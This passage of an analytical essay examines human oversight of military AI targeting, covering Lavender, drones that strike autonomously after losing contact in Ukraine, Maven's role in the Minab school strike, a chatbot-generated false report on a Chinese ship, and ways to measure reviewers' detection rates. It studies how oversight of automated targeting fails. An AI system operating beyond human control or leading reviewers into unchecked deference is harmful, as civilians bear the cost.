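In a footnote to their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. But the footnote relies on that one article, and the paper does not cover the details of the controversy. They also dispute how much time operators had, while +972's source described how much time officers spent on a target, which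 may have been less than they had.

The two accounts point to different remedies. If officers rushed, they might have caught more mistakes with more time and better information. If commanders had decided that weak evidence was enough to treat someone as a militant, an officer could spend an hour on a file, apply that standard faithfully and still approve the wrong person. Both accounts could also be true, because a lower threshold produces more names and leaves less time to review each one.

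The 10% figure is the error rate of Lavender's output before human review, not the share of strikes that killed the wrong person. If it applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The figure also seems to count only mistakes about who someone was, by criteria that +972 Magazine calls lax. A correctly identified fighter at home with a large family would not count as an error, even if the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

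Checking only whether a target is male would do little to reduce such errors, because it would miss any male civilian whose data resembled a militant's. Suppose a fifth of the people Lavender wrongly marked were women, and the officer caught all of those errors. The share of approved targets who were wrongly marked would fall from 10% to about 8%.

### When a drone loses its operator in Ukraine

In Ukraine the operator may be unable to intervene at all. A small attack drone usually sends video and receives commands by radio. Jamming can break that link, and so can hills or buildings when the drone flies low. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last part of the flight, when the operator has the closest view of the target and the best chance of noticing a civilian.

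A drone that can finish an attack by itself need not be wasted if it loses its signal. After Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a preselected target. People had exercised their judgement before launch, but nobody could call off those drones after they lost contact. That risk may be acceptable when the targets are bombers parked on a military airfield, but it would be much less acceptable when the target is a vehicle on a public road, which might pick up civilians after the operator selects it.

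Other drones reportedly choose targets too. In 2023 the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout said the drone had already carried out some attacks without an operator, on a small scale. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that could search for and select targets by itself. Both statements need some caution, because the manufacturer has a product to promote and a government at war has reasons to emphasise what its enemy is doing. A drone's capabilities also do not show how often its crews let it attack alone.

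Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks without a human approving each target, but its targets are uncrewed aircraft. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar system could safely attack people or vehicles on the ground.

The number of targets also encourages automation. People have to validate the thousands of targets that Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify each week. If a pilot must also steer each drone all the way to its target, the number of pilots limits how many attacks a unit can make at once. Letting the drone handle the final approach reduces the pilot's work, and a person can still select the target.

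Militaries have alternatives to full autonomy when radio links are jammed. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the operator connected where radio would fail. The cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. Commanders can also decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should continue, turn back or crash somewhere safe. Turning back wastes some drones but preserves the operator's power to refuse an attack, whereas a drone that continues can attack without further approval.

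*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is only loosely comparable to front-line drone warfare. A drone crew at the front may have seconds to act and no connection to the weapon, but US forces hit the school in a planned strike, and analysts had been able to study the site for years.

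### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, the attackers used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After the first day, the average fell to about 400 a day.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab that day. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

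Most other counts are compatible with that one. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian news agency ABNA, gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead, and Iranian state television gives 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Only an earlier Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), is clearly higher, at nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. The counts may date from different days, or some may include people killed elsewhere in the compound, but none of the sources explains the gap. The safest description is "more than 150, most of them children".

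Physical evidence strongly suggests that the missile was American. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran for the strike, and by September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Accounts of what happened inside the US military are less certain because they rely mostly on unnamed officials describing an unpublished report.

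Those officials described a series of missed opportunities. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US targeting database still listed it as a military facility. The table lists the points at which someone could have corrected the listing, according to the two Bloomberg reports and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

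| Opportunity | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Analysis in 2019 | An analyst noted changes at the site, but in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
| Later reviews of the building | Staff looked at it several more times, and nobody updated the database |
| Preparing the target list in Maven | The site went in with its old military label and came out as a recommended target for the first day |
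| Vetting before the war | US Central Command vetted targets, but the school remained on the list |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None of them looked at the site |
| Final check, normally 24 to 48 hours before a strike | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |

The New York Times, as cited by the Los Angeles Times, reported that almost seven years before the attack, an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The observation never reached the record that later reviewers used, so they could check the target against the database and find nothing wrong. The failure was therefore at least partly in record-keeping, not just in people's ability to spot such errors.

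If the reported dates are right, outdated imagery doesn't fully explain why reviewers missed the school. According to the same New York Times reporting, targeting officials used imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019. Albergotti argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target without newer photographs to compare. But commercial images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were in place by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Even the old imagery could therefore have shown signs of a school to someone who looked closely enough, though the military label probably gave reviewers a reason not to.

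The database problem is older than Maven. The main system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the data on critical targets took more than a year, even with new satellite images, so a force cannot leave that work to the last few days before a war.

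### What Maven did and did not do

Albergotti concludes that people, not AI, were to blame. Human analysts had compiled the list of fixed targets over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving ones. Albergotti's sources also thought that AI might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search could have found the school. The later Bloomberg account supports the conclusion that people were to blame, because the wrong label came from them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the public reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

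But AI seems to have affected how carefully people checked the label. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. If their account is right, staff made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound.

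Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract. Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be true, because software can work as its contract requires and still lead people to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

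Two decisions unrelated to software also weakened review. The administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, cutting several teams by about 90% and Central Command's from ten people to one. Staff had left these specialists out of the planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials could not say whether it would have raised questions about the school, but it would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, which is a separate task from confirming that a target is correctly labelled as military.

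In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had broken its legal duty to verify the target as far as was feasible, and that its failure was worse than negligence. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that both this strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The finding is not binding on the United States, but it implies that a military must still verify a target even when a chain of people has approved the strike.

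### An inquiry that nobody has published

Cooper ordered the Pentagon inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the results in April, one of Bloomberg's sources said, and Central Command was still reviewing them in June. In July CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

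By September, officials said that the main inquiry had been nearly complete for months. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon still had not announced the results in late November.

The delay makes it harder to judge the role of AI. The full report might show what reviewers saw on their screens, how long each spent reviewing the site and whether anyone objected. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who blamed overreliance on Maven were describing a common habit or a few people's mistakes. The officials may also have reasons to stress some causes over others. For example, those who opposed staffing cuts may be inclined to blame them.

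Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. These functions have reportedly already caught some anomalies. In June, the Pentagon announced an AI project that may allow similar automated checks, for instance against public sources such as online maps.

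These functions address a real gap, but "some anomalies" does not show how many known errors the software finds in a test, or how many valid targets it wrongly flags. A working check may also lead staff to look less closely at targets Maven does not flag, because they now have some reason to expect a warning. Staff had previously expected one without good reason, which contributed to the strike. Larry Lewis, a specialist in military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, warns in ABNA's summary that such tools can speed up existing errors if nobody properly reviews their output.

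### The Chinese ship and the late check

During the same war, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of the false report, described earlier, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's account for CNN relies on unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times, four people said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One source said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN, so the details have not been officially confirmed or denied.

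The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and gave a mistaken answer, which the analyst then had AI write up in the standard format. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

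Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without enough checking, but it fits the people who received the report less well. They apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced the finding, so they could hardly have trusted it for that reason. They trusted a familiar kind of document, which normally meant that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence. Training officers to be wary of AI would not have helped much unless they also knew where it had been used.

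Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that it misidentified the cargo, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The military called off the operation. The public accounts do not name these officials or explain why they looked again, and Keating notes that how they found the error remains unknown.

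The public facts fit several explanations of how the mistake was caught, and each would show something different about oversight. If a required check before every boarding exposed it, review worked as intended, though late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the same report might have got through on another day. If the warning came from a different agency with better information about the ship, the mistake was caught because of independent evidence.

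The analyst accepted the error, others read the report, and planners sent aircraft because of it before anyone caught the mistake. A boarding party can turn back minutes before it reaches a ship, so the final reviewers had a chance to stop the error that a missile launcher's crew would not have had. The incident gives some support to keeping people in the loop, but it also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the final reviewer.

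The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a source told CNN similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Agencies use different systems under different rules and have no single standard for checking AI output. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

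### What a count of refusals could reveal

The cases show that human approval does not by itself prevent disaster. Many people had a chance to question the Minab target, and the missiles still hit a school. The cases also show that a late check can work. But like the air-defence accidents, they cannot show how often reviewers stop mistaken attacks.

The number of known errors is no better as a guide. UN investigators examined two strikes from the first day in Iran, out of more than 1,000. Even if both were targeting mistakes, 0.2% would be only a minimum for the error rate. The Minab strike became known because it killed more than a hundred children at a site that outsiders could study in satellite images. If a strike kills three men whom the attacker has listed as fighters, there may never be an inquiry into whether they were fighters.

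A count of refusals would considerably narrow the uncertainty about how many errors reviewers catch, even with no other information about the reviewers. The share of errors they catch cannot exceed the share of recommendations they refuse divided by the share that are wrong. Lavender's reported error rate is 10%. If officers refused only 1% of its names, they caught at most a tenth of the errors, and they caught that many only if every refusal was correct. A refusal rate that low would be strong evidence that the review was nominal, whatever the military said about who made the decisions.

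A higher refusal rate would be harder to interpret. Officers who refused 10% of the names might have caught every error and approved everyone else, or they might have refused names at random and caught only a tenth of the errors. To tell the difference, investigators would have to check samples of the approved and refused targets against evidence the reviewers did not have. That is difficult in a war, but possible for fixed sites such as buildings, because later photographs can often show what a site was.

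The same records would help show whether AI made matters worse. Albergotti's sources thought that software would have found the school, while Bloomberg's thought that reliance on software contributed to missing it. Both could be right about Minab, but one case can't show whether targeting with or without the software produces fewer mistakes over thousands of targets. Comparing the two would require similar figures from before Maven, when people prepared the lists by hand from much the same database.

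Only armed forces can collect most of this information. Maven already sends proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval, so recording each refusal and the reason for it should not be technically difficult. The United States, Israel and Ukraine may have such records, but none has published a refusal rate. All three give assurances that people make the final decision, which establishes who is responsible for a strike, but without a published refusal rate outsiders cannot judge how likely that person is to stop a wrong one.

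## Can oversight be made effective, or replaced by control before use?

An armed force that wants fewer wrong strikes can improve the review of each target, or it can set tighter limits, before a system is used, on what it may attack. Better review usually takes more time, and tighter limits reduce flexibility. Supporters of the two approaches disagree less than they seem to about weapons that attack tanks. They disagree much more about weapons that attack people.

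### Training and judging first

Training slows an operation less than any other remedy because it happens beforehand. It should show people the software's mistakes so that they learn which recommendations to doubt. In Skitka's second experiment, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which need another remedy. The West Point results don't show that training in AI made the cadets less deferential.

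People also need feedback to learn which recommendations were good. A radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result, but a reviewer who approves a strike on a suspected fighter may never find out who the person was. Trainers can provide this feedback by using old cases in which later evidence settled the question. They also need to include unexpected situations, which Patriot crews were still unprepared for after the Army changed their training.

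Reviewers could also judge a site themselves before they see the software's recommendation. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that a recommendation seen first frames everything the person thinks afterwards. Buçinca's experiments support judging first, while Cabitza's experiments with doctors gave mixed results.

In targeting, it is hard in practice to hide the software's answer from the reviewer. A building usually reaches the reviewer because software has recommended it, so the reviewer knows the answer before opening the file. Staff would have to mix in sites that the software had not recommended and ask the reviewer what each one is. If a third of the files were decoys, 1,000 real recommendations would come with 500 extra files, and at 20 minutes per file the review would take 500 hours instead of 333. A force could find the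 extra time for planned strikes on buildings, but not in missile defence.

### Evidence that the software did not use

Independent evidence can raise the detection rate where training and extra time cannot. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 wrong recommendations came from outdated records, and a reviewer who had only those records caught 43 of the 100. Suppose recent photographs reveal the change at 40 of the 60 sites. The reviewer now catches those 40, the 40 errors of other kinds, and about one of the remaining 20 by chance, so the detection rate rises from 43% to 81%.

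Those numbers are invented, but Petrov's ground radars and the satellite images of Minab show how much a second source can matter. The drawback is having to wait for new evidence. A satellite may not pass over the site for hours, and a missile launcher may have moved by then.

If the screen showed the date of each record, which takes a second to read, reviewers would know where to spend that time. Similarly, a label showing that AI had helped write an intelligence report might have led someone to question the false report about the Chinese ship sooner.

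A confidence score of 90% is useful if nine in ten targets with that score turn out to be correct, because reviewers can then concentrate on the lower scores. The scores may be less reliable on new terrain or against an enemy who uses decoys. The software may also be unable to detect that a record is outdated, in which case it will give the target the same high score as before. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on decision support, warns that people trust statistical inferences too much and that the interface may not reveal flaws in the data. Warnings can also make people careless about anything without a warning, as some of Maven's users reportedly were before the Minab strike.

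### Time to check and freedom to refuse

A minimum review time would rule out 20-second approvals. The Lieber Institute article on US policy suggests "minimum review protocols" as one of the safeguards that a flexible standard of human judgement needs. Reviewing 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take one person about 83 hours, or a little over ten eight-hour shifts.

The rule can't make reviewers use the five minutes well. Cao found that people in a hurry anchor more strongly on an AI's suggestion, which is a reason to give reviewers more time, but a bored reviewer could just wait until the time is up. The rule may help more with planning, because a commander who wants twice as many strikes has to find twice as many reviewer hours and can't just tell the existing reviewers to hurry.

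Commanders might reply that the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and that five minutes per target is not feasible in a large campaign. Human Rights Watch answers that a force should not be able to choose a method that creates time pressure and then use that pressure as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for a planned air campaign, in which the attacker sets the pace. It doesn't apply to a crew with one minute to stop an incoming missile, because the enemy chose the timing.

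More time doesn't help reviewers who are afraid to reject a target. To protect them, militaries could have reviewers report to someone other than the commander who wants the strike, and require new evidence before a rejected target is reconsidered. There is little evidence that such protections work, and it consists mostly of individual cases like Petrov's.

A force could use an exercise to test whether fear keeps reviewers from refusing targets. Staff would ask reviewers privately which targets they doubted, then compare those answers with the formal refusals. If reviewers doubted far more targets than they refused, teaching them to notice more errors would achieve little. Protecting reviewers who refuse adds almost no time per target, but reviewers who feel free to refuse may also refuse more valid targets, so someone still needs to examine their refusals.

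### Planting known errors

Staff can measure a reviewer's detection rate by putting known errors into the target list, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In targeting, the system would have to make it impossible for a planted error to reach a weapon.

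A reviewer who rejects 35 of 50 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Reviewing those 50 cases at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. Testing a whole team gives a more precise estimate of the team's overall rate. If its members reject 140 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

Planting targets that staff know to be valid gives the false-rejection rate as well. The two rates can then be combined with the share of real recommendations that reviewers refuse, *r*, to estimate how often the software is wrong. Refusals consist of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and correct ones that they reject by mistake:

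r = ed + (1 − e)f, so e = (r − f)/(d − f)

Suppose reviewers refuse 70% of wrong recommendations (d), 5% of correct ones (f), and 11.5% of all real recommendations. The force can then calculate, without investigating any strikes, that the software's error rate is 10%. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 were wrong, and reviewers approved 30 of those.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the same refusals imply that about 186 recommendations were wrong and about 111 of them got through. Staff therefore need to base the planted cases on mistakes the software has made, and keep updating them.

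Planted errors may also improve review as well as measure it. They give reviewers feedback they seldom get in combat, and regular mistakes may keep reviewers alert, as varying reliability seemed to do in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment. But the main reason to plant errors is that a force could then test all the other fixes. For example, it could introduce record dates or a five-minute minimum in half its teams and see whether their detection rates rose.

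### Testing and legal review

None of these measures helps a ship's crew that has only seconds to respond, or an operator whose drone has lost its radio link. In those cases, people have to exercise control before the system is used.

Testing shows how often a system makes mistakes and under what conditions. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials without any such mistakes. Even then, trials in a desert reveal little about how the system would perform in a town.

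Lawyers can use the results to decide whether a weapon is lawful and what restrictions it needs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. In a statement to the expert group in Geneva, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it said that reviewers should understand a weapon's likely effects in different settings from realistic tests, and should advise developers to consider ways of reducing civilian harm. Such a review can lead to a design change or a rule about where troops may use the weapon.

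A legal review is finished long before an attack, so it does not slow the attack, but it cannot establish who is standing beside a particular tank. The review also loses its value if the weapon changes afterwards, for example through a software update or by learning in the field.

### Limits on what, where, when and how often

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines.

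Such limits can have a large effect. Suppose the weapon can make up to four attacks and chooses at random among the tanks and working bulldozers in its area.

| Situation | Tanks | Working bulldozers | Expected attacks on bulldozers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Night | 30 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Day, after the tanks have left | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Night, after the tanks have left | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

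Launching at night prevents almost nine in ten of the mistaken attacks, even though nobody is watching when the weapon fires. If the tanks leave before the weapon arrives, every attack it makes is a mistake, but the limit of four attacks caps the damage. A limit on how long the weapon may stay active makes this situation less likely, because the tanks have less time to leave.

Users can also restrict what counts as a target. Wood suggests requiring several sensors to agree, setting a confidence threshold, or loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not attack. Requiring agreement helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. For example, a bulldozer is loud and heavy, so it could fool both sound and vibration sensors, but a camera might recognise it.

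All these limits make the weapons less effective. The enemy may move only by day, and a weapon that attacks only when all its sensors agree will miss some tanks. Wood accepts that users may sometimes turn a sensor off, for instance on soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration. That is reasonable if the remaining sensors are good enough, but it also lets a commander who wants more targets loosen the controls. The record of the Patriot system suggests that someone should have to approve such changes.

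### Can people control a weapon that they can no longer stop?

Wood thinks control before use can be enough, even when no human is in or on the loop. Wood argues that requiring human control over every individual attack amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. It would also rule out systems that many people accept, such as those that protect ships and vehicles from missiles. Soldiers already use weapons they can't call back after firing, including artillery shells and many fire-and-forget missiles.

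The article compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature, although the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. If a sick colleague comes in and finds the room too cold, the person who set the thermostat has been careless but has not lost control. Wood argues that human control requires people only in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, and not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. The distinction comes from the philosopher Sean Welsh.

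Wood therefore distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. A commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and sends a weapon that can do it, has made the decision. An officer who accepts a name from a decision-support system may not have made any decision, even though the weapon cannot fire without the officer's approval. For this reason, Wood thinks decision support can be the greater moral and legal hazard. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also looks to decisions made before use, and proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons.

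Wood requires that the people who use the weapon act in good faith, understand its limits well enough to foresee what it will do, and confine it to a narrow area and period. The weapon also must not learn in the field. Wood says the argument is not a recommendation of such weapons.

The argument refutes the claim that control always requires someone to be watching, but it gives less support to the claim that advance control protects civilians. Wood holds that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using that control criminally. If so, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be extremely dangerous. Meaningful human control is therefore a useful concept for deciding whom to blame, but oversight is effective only if it reduces wrongful or mistaken attacks.

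The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is also less clear in practice. The commander may have chosen the grid square because decision-support software reported tanks there. Control before use then depends on the quality of that intelligence. If the report was wrong, an autonomous weapon will search the wrong place, and no reviewer will have another chance to catch the error.

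### The claim that autonomy protects civilians

US policy is close to Wood's position because its standard of "appropriate" human judgement does not require anyone to approve each attack. According to the Lieber Institute article, the amount of human input can even vary between functions of the same weapon.

Defense Department officials have repeatedly assured audiences that policy will always require a human in the loop, though it never has, according to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024). President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026, but the department had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. IANS also cites a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats had removed from the Geneva text a requirement that people review AI-identified targets.

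In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that state practice shows that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It also argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that holding back responsible innovation would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose.

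Autonomous weapons could plausibly reduce harm to civilians. A missile that steers itself onto a tank can destroy it with one warhead, while unguided artillery might need many shells and hit nearby houses. A robot can wait to see whether a stranger is armed, because no soldier dies if it waits too long. An interceptor may save people in the city below by firing faster than a person could.

But only the interceptor clearly needs to act without human approval. The missile could steer itself after a person had chosen the tank, and a remotely operated robot could wait just as long. The term "autonomous functions" covers both steering and choosing targets, so evidence that self-steering weapons spare civilians does not show that weapons that choose their own targets do. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare autonomous weapons with equally precise ones whose targets a person had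 reviewed. The passage Edwards quotes instead compares weapons that have autonomous functions with weapons that don't.

Total harm also depends on how often a force uses the weapon. If autonomy halves the civilian deaths per attack but leads to three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths rise by half. The US argument is therefore strongest for defensive systems, because how often they are used depends mainly on how often the enemy attacks.

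### Where tests and advance judgements fall short

Human Rights Watch doubts that testing can be relied on so heavily. Engineers can prove mathematically that some conventional software meets its specification, but this is hard to do with AI, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which show only part of how a system will behave. Data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. The organisation also rejects fielding a system early and fixing it later, because people would die from faults the developers had not yet found. Its briefing concerns decision support, but these difficulties apply at least as much to a weapon that nobody can correct after launch.

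Some environments are much easier to test for than others. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground (*We Shot the Wrong People*, 2026). On a city street, a person at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that judging such a scene requires an understanding of intent, and that computers lack it.

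Ramos's own experience complicates the argument. In 2009, Ramos, an experienced leader on the spot, authorised the platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concedes that AI that flagged contradictions in the data might have changed the outcome. This supports using AI to challenge a person's judgement, but it doesn't show that the person judges better than a machine would. Any claim about what machines cannot recognise may also become outdated as the machines improve.

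The ICRC's objection depends less on the state of the technology. According to its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". This matters because a person's legal protection can change from one moment to the next. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. Conversely, Villar notes that a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so. A commander who sets a target profile in advance can't know who will be surrendering when the weapon strikes.

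A weapon could in principle check for surrender at the moment of attack, but an ICRC legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) doubts that current technology can read the contextual signals as a person would. Better recognition would weaken this objection. Testers would still have to anticipate enough of the many ways soldiers surrender, some of which are improvised.

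The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire such weapons.

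These proposals could allow Wood's main example, since a tank is military by nature and the ICRC also favours limits on area and time. Wood and the ICRC could probably agree on an anti-tank weapon that operates for an hour in an empty valley. They disagree about weapons that attack people, which Wood's general argument includes and the ICRC would prohibit. The ICRC has the better case here, because it is far easier to keep bulldozers out of an area than to make sure that nobody in it will surrender or be wounded.

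### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons that kill people even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, says no machine should ever have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC sees "a fundamental ethical concern" in letting an algorithm make such decisions, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

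Türk's reasons are that machines cannot assess context as people do, that they cannot understand the value of a human life, and that nobody can hold them to account. The first is a claim about ability that tests could one day disprove, but greater accuracy would not remove the other two objections. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers.

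Wood answers that machines do not decide anything, but carry out a process that people have set up, and that those people remain responsible for the result. This deals fairly well with accountability, provided that courts and commanders hold the users responsible. It does not fully answer the moral objection, because opponents can restate it without the word "decide" by saying that it is wrong to kill someone when no human has considered whether that particular person should die.

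Artillery also kills people whom no one has considered individually, and few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban it. They could reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, selects people because they match a profile, and that being killed for that reason is degrading. Argument cannot easily settle whether this difference is morally deep or only disturbing.

Anyone who holds that a human must make the decision, however accurate autonomous weapons become, has to accept more civilian deaths if those weapons turn out to be safer. For example, a campaign might kill ten civilians by mistake with human approval and five with autonomous weapons. Many people would find the five extra deaths unacceptable, though some might accept them to prevent a world in which governments can kill without needing anyone's consent.

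The objection to killing by algorithm applies to autonomous weapons and also to strikes that a person gives final approval with little thought. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has hardly considered whether that man should die.

### Where Anthropic drew its line

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute article, the company had also sought contractual limits on mass surveillance, which the Pentagon resisted. US forces still reportedly used the Maven system with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help select weapons during the war with Iran, which began that month, according to Human Rights Watch.

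Villar says the refusal could be valuable but objects to its implication that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard. In Villar's view, software that produces finished target profiles can leave an officer as little room for real judgement as an autonomous weapon would.

The positions differ most clearly when applied to both kinds of system.

| | Autonomous weapon with limits set in advance | Software that proposes targets for a person to approve |
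|---|---|---|
| United States | Acceptable if people exercise appropriate judgement | Acceptable if it informs human judgement and does not replace it |
| Wood | Can be permissible if competent users limit it tightly | Can be the greater hazard if users defer to it |
| ICRC | Only against objects that are military by nature | Outside its proposals on autonomous weapons |
| Human Rights Watch | Treaty with prohibitions and regulations | Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist |
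| Anthropic | Refused for its own models if fully autonomous | Its model reportedly helped select targets |
| Villar | Doubtful where legality depends on context | Approval is not enough if the software generates the target profiles |

Villar is right that Anthropic's restriction is a poor guide to danger. It would forbid a weapon that attacks only tanks, for one hour, in an empty desert, but allow strikes on a list of 1,000 suspected fighters if an officer took 20 seconds to approve each one. Those strikes would be a far greater threat to civilians.

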